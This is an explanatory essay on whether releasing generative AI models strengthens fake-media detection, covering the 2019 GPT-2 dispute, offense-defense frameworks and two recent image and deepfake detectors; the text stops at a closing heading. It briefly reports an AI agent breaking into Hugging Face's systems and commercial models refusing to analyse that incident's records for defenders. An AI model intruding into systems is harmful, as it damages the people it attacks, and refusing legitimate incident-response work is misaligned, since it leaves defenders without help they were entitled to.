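# Does publishing generative AI capabilities strengthen detection?

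## What is the argument for publishing, and where did it come from?

Generative AI systems, or *generators*, produce images, video, speech and text that people can mistake for authentic. A program that drafts product descriptions can also write fake reviews, and one that narrates audiobooks can imitate a relative's voice on the phone. Platforms, newsrooms and banks therefore want *detectors*, systems that judge whether an item came from a generator. Most detectors are machine-learning models trained on large numbers of authentic and synthetic items to tell the two apart.

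People who build detectors thus depend on examples, and the easiest source is generators that others have published. Developers have concluded from this that releasing a generator, even a dangerous one, makes the public safer, because defenders cannot prepare for what they have never seen. The argument took its modern form in 2019, in a dispute over text generators, though much of its vocabulary comes from the older field of software security.

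### What publication can consist of

A developer can publish its work by showing a model to journalists, posting samples of its output, writing a paper, sharing code, selling access, or releasing the *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A developer who declines one of these may well choose another. Releasing the weights is the hardest to undo, because anyone who has them can run and alter the generator on private machines, where the developer can no longer watch or stop them.

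*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) puts release options on a six-level scale: fully closed, gradual or staged access, hosted access, access through a cloud service or programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. People often call both of the last two "open source". According to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), a fully open release includes source code, weights, training data and documentation, whereas a downloadable one usually offers the weights and architecture but withholds other parts. The scale is still a standard reference, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for tiered access to advanced AI, begins its survey of earlier work with it.

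Two cautious forms of publishing are important to this history. *Staged release* means releasing a capability in steps, with time between them to watch for misuse. *Managed access* means sharing a capability, or details of it, only with vetted people.

### How to score a detector

A detector normally gives each item a score, and its operator sets a cut-off above which an item counts as synthetic. For example, a detector might score five authentic and five synthetic photographs between 0 and 1, with the cut-off at 0.5. If the operator then runs it on a second batch that a social media platform has compressed, every score might come out half as high.

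| | Scores of authentic photographs | Scores of synthetic photographs | True positive rate | False positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 0.04, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.40, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90, 0.96 | 80% | 20% | 0.96 |
| Second batch | 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30 | 0.20, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45, 0.48 | 0% | 0% | 0.96 |

In the first batch, four of the five synthetic photographs score above 0.5, so the *true positive rate* is 80%. One of the five authentic photographs also does, so the *false positive rate* is 20%. The *AUC* (area under the curve) does not depend on the cut-off. It is the chance that a random synthetic item scores higher than a random authentic one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. The five synthetic and five authentic photographs make 25 pairs. The synthetic photograph scores higher in all but one, where it scores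 0.40 and the authentic one scores 0.60, so the AUC is 24/25, or 0.96.

The second batch has the same ranking and so the same AUC, but the detector flags nothing. Its *calibration* has failed, meaning that the fixed cut-off no longer separates real from synthetic items on new material. A detector with a high AUC in a paper can therefore be useless in the field. An operator could recover the earlier results by lowering the cut-off to 0.25, but would need labeled examples of the new material to find that out.

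In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) tested a detector on matched pairs of news articles, one human-written and one machine-written. The detector gave the machine-written article the higher score in 98.8% of pairs, but it classified only 91.6% of articles correctly when it was given them one at a time. The team attributed the difference to calibration.

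Many papers report accuracy, the share of all items that a detector classifies correctly, on test sets with equal numbers of real and synthetic items. These figures overstate how useful a detector is where authentic items greatly outnumber synthetic ones. In a million posts of which 10,000 are synthetic, a detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds would catch 9,500 synthetic posts but also flag 49,500 authentic ones, so roughly five in six flags would be wrong. In August 2019, OpenAI, the company at the center of that year's dispute, estimated that a deployed text detector would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. Methods at the time reached the low to mid 90s.

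### The dispute of 2019

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, that works by repeatedly predicting the next word. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses OpenAI feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated spam and phishing. The company published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". The term "responsible disclosure" comes from software security, where researchers who find a flaw in a program customarily warn its maker before telling the public. OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce its work, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to allow time for discussion.

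Objections to OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model came within days. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), an essay on the site of the teaching and research group fast.ai, argued for release, though its author claimed no final answer. (A zero-day is a software flaw that attackers can use before its maker has a fix.) The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* also called for release. EFF, the digital rights group, took no position on whether withholding was right but thought OpenAI had handled it badly by hinting at dangers without supporting its hints. Others defended the decision. In March, Eric Zelikman argued in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* that fake media had never been so easy to make and that weighing misuse before release was the only sustainable course.

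The case for publishing as a form of defense came chiefly from the University of Washington, where Rowan Zellers and colleagues built Grover, a model that writes an article from a headline, to study it as a threat. Human raters found propaganda more trustworthy after Grover had rewritten it (2.42 against 2.19 on a three-point scale). But a detector built from Grover identified Grover's articles with 92% accuracy, against 73% for the next best detector. Zellers and colleagues concluded that "release of generators is critical", since keeping them private would leave "little recourse against adversarial attacks".

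Zellers explained his reasons at more length that July in *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient. First, he argued that the generators of the time were too weak and too hard to steer to do much damage. Second, they were easy to copy, since the largest Grover model cost $35,000 to train and a serious adversary could afford a bigger one. Third, research on defenses needed the weights themselves, because a restricted interface for researchers would either fail to stop misuse or get in the way of their work.

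The first reason was temporary, as Zellers more or less acknowledged by locating the true danger in "even bigger models". The second shows that withholding achieves little, but not that publishing helps anyone catch fakes. Only the third is about detection. Zellers's practice was also more cautious than the argument. The team put the smaller models online but gave the largest only to research teams that applied and passed a check, more than 30 of them by then. Its weights became public some months later. Zellers called this managed access "far from ideal" because his group had made up the rules by itself. He wanted the field to agree on norms that would discourage releasing attacks without accompanying defenses.

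In September 2019, Salesforce, a business software company, released several full-size versions of CTRL at once. With 1.63 billion parameters, CTRL was the largest text generator anyone had made public. In *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation*, the company compared the decision to information security research, where investigators need access to dangerous tools to guard against them, and said it hoped CTRL would advance detection research. Experts at the Partnership on AI, a body that brings together companies and civil society groups, reviewed the release beforehand, and the download came with a code of conduct that the team acknowledged had no legal force. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, recount that Richard Socher, Salesforce's chief scientist, had first criticized OpenAI by arguing that such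 models were not dangerous, but by September accepted that they were and considered the danger a reason for openness.

Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, set out to show that OpenAI's caution was futile. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, describes how they rebuilt the full-size GPT-2 with no earlier experience in language modeling, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing provided by Google. They reasoned that many others could do the same and that large language models were the best available means of countering generated text, so they released their model.

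The replication is good evidence that secrecy would not last, but weaker evidence than it seems that secrecy made no difference. The students adapted the code that the Grover team had published, found much of it "readily reusable", and hardly changed its settings, so one release had made the next easier. Not everyone who copied GPT-2 published the copy, either. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it, and none had yet released a full-size model. Connor Leahy of the Technical University of Munich had meant to publish his but changed his mind after talking with other researchers. Judging how good a copy was also took more skill than making one. Leahy admitted in an *Addendum* to his account that his model was not identical to OpenAI's and that he had made beginner's mistakes in evaluating it.

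OpenAI moved toward its critics' position in stages. In May it released a medium-sized GPT-2 and, more usefully for detection, some 250,000 samples of text for each setting of all four model sizes, including the two it was still withholding. Anyone could now train a detector on the full model's output without being able to run the model. OpenAI released a larger version in August and the full model in November, together with a detector of its own. It adopted the critics' argument, saying it released the full model "to facilitate detection of outputs of GPT-2 models". It also cited a lack of strong evidence of misuse and a survey in which readers rated the full model's articles barely more credible than those of the version already public (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10). The finding on misuse is hard to weigh, since OpenAI was mostly watching public forums and said itself that state-backed groups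 would be difficult to see.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the report that accompanied the release, accepted only part of the argument. It agreed with the Grover team that releasing generators helped defense, but added that "releasing models enables misuse itself and defenses are not impenetrable". By then both sides agreed that motivated actors could replicate the models, but they still disagreed about how much a detector is worth.

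### Detection and open science

The people who released these models rarely separated the general case for open science from the claim that publishing guards against misuse. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) began their explanation for publishing everything with openness and replicability as parts of "the scientific ethos", a reason that would apply even to a generator nobody could ever detect. The company's announcement added the claim about misuse. The case for open science is strong. Shevlane and Dafoe list economic growth, scientific progress and better oversight of laboratories among the benefits of openness, but set them aside to ask only whether publication reduces misuse. A release can worsen security and still be worth making for those other reasons, but the benefits to science are not evidence that anyone will catch more fakes.

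The Brown students' work shows that a release can help research a great deal while doing little for detection. To train their copy of GPT-2, they assembled a dataset, OpenWebText, which peaked at about 1.2 million downloads in one month of 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). Almost none of that contribution relates to detection, although the dataset was used to train RoBERTa, the Facebook language model on which OpenAI built its GPT-2 detector. Such indirect benefits are real, but nobody could have offered them in advance as a reason to release a particular generator.

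### The four premises

Without the appeal to open science, the claim that publishing a generator makes people safer from it rests on four premises.

1. Detectors can learn from what developers publish.
2. What they learn carries over to the generators that attackers actually use.
3. Defenders have a working detector in place by the time attackers exploit the capability.
4. Attackers gain less from the publication than defenders do.

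The 2019 evidence supported the first premise better than the second. Grover and OpenAI's detector both supported the first, at least for text from a known model. Salesforce found an early reason to doubt the second when it later built a detector of its own. Its *A Language Detector for Identifying Machine-Generated Text* reported that training on GPT-2 output worked relatively well against CTRL, but training on CTRL output worked poorly against GPT-2, and that success on these two models did not necessarily extend to others. If the second premise is false, publishing a generator helps only against people who use that generator, and they may have it only because it was published.

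The participants hardly examined the third premise. Zellers's wish for norms against releasing attacks without defenses implies that timing matters, but nobody measured how long defenders took to respond. The first three premises together decide whether publication improves detection, and the fourth decides whether the improvement outweighs the harm. On the fourth, the publishers pointed to the low cost of training a model, $35,000 for Grover and $50,000 for the copy of GPT-2, which a government or a criminal organization could easily afford. That argument applies only to attackers who could have trained a model anyway, not to people who would never have spent the money or known how to, and who could now download the weights for free.

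## When does published knowledge help defenders more than attackers?

The same paper or download usually reaches both attackers and defenders, so it is hard to judge which side gains more by looking at only one. In 2020, Shevlane and Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford, offered a way to compare the two by borrowing a term from international relations, where the offense-defense balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Their *offense-defense balance of knowledge* describes whether a piece of published knowledge helps attackers or defenders more.

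Published research can help defenders more than attackers even when attacking is easier than defending. For example, telephone fraud may be much easier to commit than to prevent, but a paper on voice cloning could still be more useful to the people preventing it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) makes the related point that, for policy on hacking, whether and how AI shifts the balance matters more than which side has the advantage.

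### Two earlier models

Shevlane and Dafoe drew on research about other kinds of secrets. Computer security experts say that there is no security through obscurity, while the military says that loose lips sink ships. In *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, Swire (2004), a legal scholar, asked how disclosure could both improve security and harm it. He began with how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, according to the synopsis in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*. In his model, disclosing open-source software helps defenders a lot and attackers little, while disclosing military secrets does the opposite. Sharing information about threats can help both sides a good deal, and repeating what is already public does little for either.

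Secrecy protects a military base best against the first attack, but hackers can easily probe a firewall or a mass-market program again and again and learn what its makers hoped to hide. *Security by Obscurity*, a response from CITP, a technology policy center at Princeton, restates the rule that secrecy helps little where probing is easy and more where it is difficult or impossible.

This reasoning transfers poorly to generators. Swire was mostly concerned with secrets that protect a defense, whereas publishing a generator gives attackers a tool. A fraudster who calls a bank repeatedly may learn how it checks callers, but won't obtain a voice generator that way. The slogan about obscurity, which the Grover team also invoked in 2019, supports openness about defenses that attackers can probe better than it supports releasing generators.

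In *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, Shapiro and Siegel (2010) asked when a government should release information that terrorists could use. In one of their models, both sides search for weak points in society, and general information speeds up both searches. Terrorists who search longer may find a better target, but they also give the government more time to fix what it finds. Release therefore helps society when society uses the information more efficiently than terrorists do. Shapiro and Siegel think this is the usual case, because small underground groups can do little research. They cite two academics who used published data on fingerprint readers to show that terrorists could evade the fingerprint system at US borders by degrading their prints. Scanning more fingers from travelers with poor prints would fix this, and the program was adopting a version of this fix.

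In another model, the government already knows of a weak point and must decide whether to reveal it. Revealing it makes terrorists more likely to know about it but makes an attack less likely to succeed. Suppose disclosure cuts the chance that an attack succeeds from 50% to 30%, and terrorists are then certain to know of the weak point. If they had an 80% chance of knowing already, the chance that they know of it and succeed falls from 40% to 30%. If they had a 10% chance of knowing already, it rises from 5% to 30%.

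Shapiro and Siegel also doubted that sharing information only with selected people would capture most of the benefit of publishing it. Officials often do not know which outsiders would spot a problem, and the managers of the fingerprint system had never thought of the trick the academics found. Selective sharing works better for a specific weak point, because the government then knows whom to tell.

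### The factors

Shevlane and Dafoe turned these ideas into a longer list of questions. For attackers, the first is *counterfactual possession*, meaning whether an attacker would have obtained the knowledge without the publication. The more likely attackers are to discover it independently or get it from one another, the less harm the publication does. Attackers must also be able to absorb and apply the knowledge, which means coming across it, understanding it and having whatever else an attack requires. That may be almost nothing if the publication is a finished tool, or a great deal if it is a theoretical paper.

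Knowledge meant for defense can also help attackers. Someone who knows how a detector works can design fakes to get past it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of tools that find software flaws, which may help criminals find the same flaws. It treats how to steer the balance toward defense as an open question.

As with attackers, how much defenders gain from a publication depends on whether they would have had the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. A publication may give them an insight or alert them to a threat, but neither helps much if they already had it. When a technology has one obvious misuse, for example, a warning is redundant. Shevlane and Dafoe also ask how many more people will work on a solution because of the publication. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) gives some cause for pessimism on this question.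 In the surveys of AI security it examined, papers on attacks were often more numerous and better rewarded than papers on defenses, and reviewers tended to hold defenses to a higher standard.

More researchers help only if a solution exists. Some weaknesses are superficial, but others are part of how a system works, and a powerful enough attack may overwhelm any defense. The solution must then reach everyone who needs it. A website's owner can change its code once for all its users, but a new kind of door lock has to be installed door by door. The 2026 paper on incentives suggests that this stage, which includes engineering, maintenance and adoption, may be the bottleneck in many areas.

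Shevlane and Dafoe apply these questions to each form of disclosure, because a paper, its code and the model weights help different people. Shevlane and Dafoe place the actors who gain most from any disclosure in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, where they can use the knowledge but could not discover it themselves. A state agency with its own AI researchers may gain little from the weights of a voice generator, and someone who cannot install the software also gains little. A fraud ring with one competent programmer and no budget for training a model gains the most.

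Publishing a discovery gives a new ability to people who can use it but could not have made it themselves. This group is larger when only a handful of scientists could have made the discovery, or when almost anyone can use the result, as with ready-made attack code that novices can run. Publishing model weights mainly helps people who could not pay to train the model, while publishing code helps those who could not have written it from the paper.

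The same reasoning applies to defenders, but the result is less encouraging. Large platforms can train their own generators, and a small newsroom may be unable to use the weights. University researchers can often train a detector but may not be able to afford to train a large generator, so they are likely to gain the most from a release. However, they do not run the platforms and telephone networks where a detector would have to work.

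### A software bug and a cloned voice

Shevlane and Dafoe contrast software flaws with a case in which criminals used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. They do not work through every factor for either case, but the factors are easy to apply.

| Factor | A bug that the vendor can patch | A cloned voice of a chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have it anyway? | Often. Bugs are plentiful and easier to find than scientific results. | Skilled groups might. Ordinary fraudsters would not. |
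| Can attackers use it? | Yes, if someone writes attack code, but only until users install the patch. | Yes, if they can download a working generator. Few could build one from a paper. |
| Can attackers exploit defensive knowledge? | Yes. A patch shows where the flaw was. | Yes. Fraudsters can test their fakes on a public detector. |
| Would defenders have it anyway? | Often not. The vendor may have missed this flaw among many. | Large technology firms probably would. Most companies would not. |
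| Who looks for a solution? | The vendor, which owns the code. | Detector researchers, banks, telephone companies and employers, none of them in charge. |
| Does a solution exist? | Yes. A patch usually removes the flaw completely, often within weeks. | Partly. Detectors miss some fakes, and checking a caller's identity works only if people do it. |
| What does it cost to spread? | Little. Many programs update themselves. | A lot. People must change a habit, or someone must screen their calls. |

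Software bugs and phone fraud differ most in whether a fix exists and how easily it can be spread. A bug is a mistake, and removing it takes away nothing useful. Phone fraudsters exploit people's habit of recognizing one another by voice, which is useful and which no vendor can update. Shevlane and Dafoe call such weaknesses social vulnerabilities, and expect AI to be used to exploit them more than other technologies are, because AI automates what people normally do for themselves. Warning the public can also do harm, since people who learn to distrust what they hear and read may stop believing things that are true.

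Outside AI, too, defenders cannot always use published knowledge to protect themselves. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. Research on HIV has not yet produced a vaccine. Publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have helped countries build bombs but not shelters. Software has the most open disclosure norms, but its flaws are unusually easy to fix once they are disclosed.

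The chief executive's company, however, had an easier remedy than learning to distrust every voice. A firm can require staff to call back on a known number before they send money, and its management can impose the rule in a day. A family that gets a call from a supposed relative in trouble has nobody to impose such a rule. How hard it is to change a habit therefore depends on whether someone has the authority to change it, and some uses of AI will be easier to defend against than the general contrast with software suggests. To adopt the call-back rule, a firm only needs to know that voice cloning works, which it can learn from a demonstration or a news report without access to the model's weights.

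### Why publication may do less for security in AI

Advocates of publication can reply that defenders need not change social habits if a detector can catch the fakes. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that a generator can help to build a detector, but see two obstacles. The first is that attackers can adapt. When the Grover team filtered out the articles its detector recognized, the rest were harder to detect unless the team trained the detector on many of them. The second is that even a good detector may be impractical. To catch the false chief executive, a telephone company might have to monitor private calls, pay for a lot of computation and interrupt some genuine conversations.

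Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the claim that attackers would get the knowledge anyway, at least in the form it often took in 2019. Advocates of release tended to point to governments, which could train their own text generators. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that all potential wrongdoers count, not only the most capable. Many lack the staff and computing power, and many who could rebuild a model from a paper could not have come up with the idea behind it. Some of the most important defenders, however, are companies such as Facebook, which employ many AI researchers and so would often have reached the same insight themselves. Defenders can therefore be more likely than attackers to have the knowledge without publication, which weakens the case for publishing.

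Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They supported this with argument and examples, not measurements. They also compared AI research with the most manageable case for software flaws, in which the vendor has time to prepare a patch and users install it promptly.

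### Does it matter that someone else will publish?

The most contestable choice in Shevlane and Dafoe's framework is to exclude *counterfactual publication*, the possibility that another group will soon release the same thing or that similar work is already public. Researchers often use this possibility to defend a publication. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt, since otherwise every group can excuse itself by pointing to the others.

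In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) focus on *marginal risk*, the risk that an open model (one with widely available weights) adds to what closed models and existing technologies already allow. In their framework, an analyst names the threat and the attackers, describes the risk and the defenses that exist without open models, and then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk. The analyst also considers how easily defenses could adapt and states the assumptions.

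The team applied this test to seven studies of misuse, and only the one on child sexual abuse material covered every step. A study of voice cloning, for example, identified the threat clearly but made little comparison with closed models or other technologies. The incomplete studies may still be correct, but they cannot show by themselves that open models have raised the risk.

The marginal risk of open models varies by use, so it doesn't justify releasing everything. Kapoor and colleagues judged it low for automated bug-finding, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too, but considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but open models run on ordinary laptops and let users with little skill produce pictures of a specific person. The judgment on bug-finding dates from February 2024,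 when the team knew of no confirmed case of attackers using open models to find bugs, and the tools have improved greatly since.

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that small increases add up. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 5% over the one before, none looks alarming, yet together they raise it by 63%. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and recommends that companies or regulators first set a tolerable level of risk, then measure marginal risk against it. Better defenses could also keep each increase small. Shevlane and Dafoe worried similarly about judging papers one at a time. Critics said in 2019 that GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be useful for propaganda, but within months other teams had built generators that were easier to steer.

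The exclusion suits people setting a norm that others are likely to follow. It is poor advice for a developer whose rivals will publish regardless, because withholding an eleventh voice cloner protects nobody when ten equally good ones are available. In 2019 a norm still seemed possible, because several groups had copied GPT-2 and held back their copies. Such a norm seems less likely now. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a strong reasoning model, and no American laboratory had control over that decision. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, reports a July 2026 finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that, in cybersecurity tests, leading open-weight models match closed ones released four to seven months earlier. The gap was previously six to ten months. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) also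 describes a considerably narrower gap.

Marginal risk fits these conditions better, but according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with the alternatives. Even a careful comparison on release day would not be conclusive, since users can later retrain a model in ways that weaken its protections.

### Putting numbers on the factors

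The framework assigns no weights to its entries. It doesn't specify how many extra frauds a better detector would justify, so two people could agree on every entry for the cloned voice and still disagree about whether to publish. Swire's model had no numbers either. *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a Shostack + Friends Blog post that praised the paper, called the model "semi-mathematical" because it ranked effects only as high or low.

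Commey supplies some mathematics. Suppose a developer withholds a model, and a group of people finds adequate substitutes at a rate of λ per year, whether by building them, stealing them or waiting for a competitor's release. Commey thus counts the publications by others that Shevlane and Dafoe leave out. The chance that the group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λt). If the capability is worth *q* to the group, releasing the model at the start adds on average

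q × e^(−λt)

to what the group can do at that date. This gives the Goldilocks zone a formula: people with few skills have a small *q*, people with many have a large λ, and the product is greatest for those in between. The table gives the gains after one year.

| Assumptions | Added to attackers | Added to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers find substitutes somewhat faster (λ of 0.95 against 0.70) and the model is equally useful to both | 0.39 | 0.50 |
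| Defenders find substitutes much faster (1.5 against 0.2), equal usefulness | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Attackers find substitutes much faster (2 against 0.5), but the model is five times as useful to them | 0.68 | 0.61 |

Withholding AI capabilities can hold back defenders more than the attackers it is meant to stop. Commey describes an incident in July 2026 in which an AI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The response team sent records of the attack to commercial models, which refused to analyze them because their safeguards treated the records as attack material. The team finished the work with GLM 5.2, a model whose weights it could run on its own machines. This is one incident, and nobody tested how much difference GLM 5.2 made. The team also benefited from using a published model as a tool, whereas the argument about detectors requires that defenders benefit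 from studying published models as threats.

The case for release is weaker when the attacker is an opportunistic fraudster. Someone who would never find a substitute has a λ close to zero, so a release gives that person its full value however long the developer might have waited. In the cloned voice case, these people may be the larger part of the problem.

Commey also calculates when it helps to give selected defenders a model before everyone else. The head start succeeds if they put a defense in place before the public release and before attackers find a substitute for the model. If defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months, a one-year head start succeeds about 11% of the time, and making it unlimited barely raises that chance. If defenders need about five months and attackers about a year, the same one-year head start succeeds roughly 70% of the time.

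Commey then compared restricted access, a head start for defenders, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Each policy was best in some combinations. Open weights with safeguards was best most often, in 44% of them, and restricted access was best in 18%. But the share for restricted access fell to 8% when Commey narrowed the range of assumptions and rose to 32% when he widened it, so the percentages depend on the assumptions chosen and are not the probability that a policy is right.

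Commey lists six quantities the model needs that nobody has measured. They include the time capable attackers need to find a substitute, the number of attackers who could act only with an easy public release, and the time defenders take to turn access into working protection. For synthetic media, the dates when generators and detectors appeared give at least a rough estimate of the defenders' delay.

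## What does a detector need from a generator?

How quickly defenders can respond to a new generator depends partly on what they need from it. If they need the model weights to build a detector, they cannot start until the developer releases the weights or somebody copies the model. If they need only a few sample images, they can get them from a paid service. If they need nothing from the generator, they can prepare for systems that nobody has published, and the argument for publishing becomes much weaker. Two image detectors from 2026 need almost nothing from the generator.

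### Scoring an image against a sentence

In *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe SaySee, a detector that they never trained on fakes. It uses a vision-language model that other researchers had already trained on vast numbers of captioned images. The model converts any picture or text into a long list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and gives a picture an embedding close to that of a text describing it. Xu and colleagues subtracted the embedding of "a real image" from that of "an AI-generated image" to get a direction that points from real toward generated. An image's score measures how far its embedding lies along that direction.

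If embeddings had only two numbers, and those of the two sentences were (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), the direction would be their difference, (0.2, −0.2). SaySee scores an image by multiplying the image's numbers by those of the direction and adding the products. An image at (0.7, 0.5) would score 0.14 − 0.10 = 0.04, and one at (0.6, 0.7) would score 0.12 − 0.14 = −0.02, so the first looks more like a generated image.

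These two sentences alone did better than most purpose-built detectors. Xu and colleagues tested them on 24 public collections with images from more than 90 generators. The mean AUC was 95.7% with a vision-language model called PE-Core and 93.5% with another called MoE-ViE. The best of 11 detectors trained on fakes reached 94.0%.

The direction also responded to features that often accompany AI images but don't show that an image is AI-generated. With MoE-ViE, real 3D renders scored 3.6 standard deviations higher than real photographs, and real paintings 2.3 higher. Say, one half of the method, corrects for this by naming the kind of picture on both sides of the comparison. It compares "an AI-generated painting of an animal" with "a painting of an animal made by a human artist", does the same for 50 combinations of image type and subject, and averages the results. The generated side also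 includes sentences naming 18 popular generators, such as "a painting generated by Midjourney". Together these changes raised the mean AUC from 93.5 to 98.0 with MoE-ViE, and from 95.7 to 96.3 with PE-Core.

File formats needed a different remedy because the models do not link them to words. Saving a photograph in WebP, a common web format, raised its score, but a direction built from format names separated JPEG files from uncompressed ones no better than guessing. See, the other half of the method, therefore measures the effect of format and size on real photographs. Xu and colleagues saved 211 photographs in 133 combinations of size and format and recorded how far each combination shifted the score. For a new image, See estimates the combination from the embedding and subtracts the expected shift. It corrects for image type and subject in a similar way. If the image that scored 0.04 resembles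 a WebP file, and WebP adds 0.01 to the scores of real photographs, its final score is 0.03. This is above the cut-off of 0.0267 used with MoE-ViE, so SaySee would flag the image.

See hardly changed the mean AUC, which ended at 98.2 with MoE-ViE and 96.8 with PE-Core. See made more difference when real and generated images came in different formats. Xu and colleagues tried 16 pairings of formats, and in the worst of them See raised the AUC with MoE-ViE from 90.0 to 94.6. The best trained detector reached 91.1 in its own worst pairing.

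SaySee's strongest rival overall, SimplicityPrevails, puts a simple classifier on top of another general vision model, DINOv3. SimplicityPrevails was trained on about 320,000 images, and all the fakes came from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a generator from 2022. Xu and colleagues sorted 67 generators by release date and calculated the mean AUC for each period.

| Generators released | Number of generators | SimplicityPrevails | SaySee with PE-Core | SaySee with MoE-ViE |
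|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 or earlier | 18 | 99.2 | 99.3 | 99.8 |
| 2023 | 6 | 98.9 | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| 2024 | 11 | 94.4 | 98.0 | 99.2 |
| First half of 2025 | 13 | 93.7 | 98.2 | 98.6 |
| Second half of 2025 | 14 | 88.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| 2026 | 5 | 78.8 | 92.4 | 95.0 |

Both detectors do worse on newer generators, but the rival loses 20 points while SaySee with MoE-ViE loses fewer than five. The last row covers only five generators. The rival's examples were four years old by then, so the table does not show how SaySee would compare with a regularly retrained detector.

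An operator would also get worse results than an AUC of 95 suggests. At its fixed cut-off, SaySee with MoE-ViE flagged 88.9% of generated images across all 24 collections, but only 76.5% in the eight collections with the latest generators. In one of these, which consists mostly of text-heavy layouts from GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2, it flagged 17.8%. The collection's makers had altered half the images, and SaySee did better on the unaltered half.

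On items found circulating online, SaySee had a true positive rate of 93.8% and a false positive rate of 2.5%. At these rates, it would correctly flag 9,380 posts and wrongly flag 24,750 in a million posts of which 10,000 are synthetic.

### Making fakes out of real faces

Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2026), in *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis*, also did without real fakes in training, but they replaced them with imitations. Their detector, BlenD, looks for manipulated faces in video. Many such videos are composites, in which a generator produces only the face and software pastes it into a real frame. Along the border the software mixes the two, so that each pixel is

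M × face + (1 − M) × background,

where M is 1 inside the face, 0 outside it, and something in between at the edge. If M is 0.3, a face pixel of brightness 200 and a background pixel of brightness 100 combine into one of 130. This step, alpha blending, leaves a faint seam and small mismatches in color and sharpness, whichever generator made the face.

Researchers can produce such a seam without a generator. In 2022 Kaede Shiohara and Toshihiko Yamasaki proposed *self-blended images*, which a program makes by copying a real photograph, altering the copy slightly and pasting the copied face back onto the original. The resulting image has a deepfake's seam but no AI-generated content.

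Yermakov and colleagues suspected that detectors trained on actual deepfakes had mostly learned to recognize this seam. They took detectors trained on FaceForensics++, a standard collection of manipulated videos from 2019, and tested them on self-blended images, which were not in their training data. Two of them reached mean AUCs above 97. They then added self-blended images to a new detector's training data. When they labeled the additions fake, its mean AUC on 15 deepfake datasets rose from 89.3 to 91.1, and when they labeled them real, it fell to 82.8. In a third experiment, they brightened the faces in real videos by 10% and pasted them back with a sharp edge. One leading detector distinguished these from other real videos with an AUC above 96, so it might well flag a picture that someone had only retouched.

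BlenD's training set contained 25,000 real faces and 25,000 self-blended images, but no real deepfakes. BlenD's mean AUC on the 15 datasets, released between 2019 and 2025, was 91.3. GenD, the best earlier detector in the comparison, was trained on real deepfakes and reached 90.4. The 0.9-point lead is small, but it means that leaving out real deepfakes did not lower average performance.

Real deepfakes could even be worse training material than self-blended images. Yermakov and colleagues trained the same model twice on each of five datasets, once with the dataset's own fakes and once with self-blended images, and tested it on the other datasets. For four of the five, the model scored 9 to 22 points higher when trained with self-blended images. With the fakes from DeepSpeak 2, a 2025 dataset, it scored 67.6, compared with 90.0 with self-blended images. The fakes in one dataset share quirks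 that fakes elsewhere lack, and a detector can learn those quirks. However, the comparison favors self-blended images because most of the test datasets consist of pasted faces.

BlenD does much worse on fakes that have no seam from a pasted face. Its AUC was 55.0 on videos from LivePortrait, which animates portraits, 62.3 on videos from MEMO, which makes talking-head videos, and 71.5 on faces produced whole by a generator. BlenD therefore lets defenders do without samples from generators only as long as attackers keep pasting faces.

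### Did these detectors really need no fakes?

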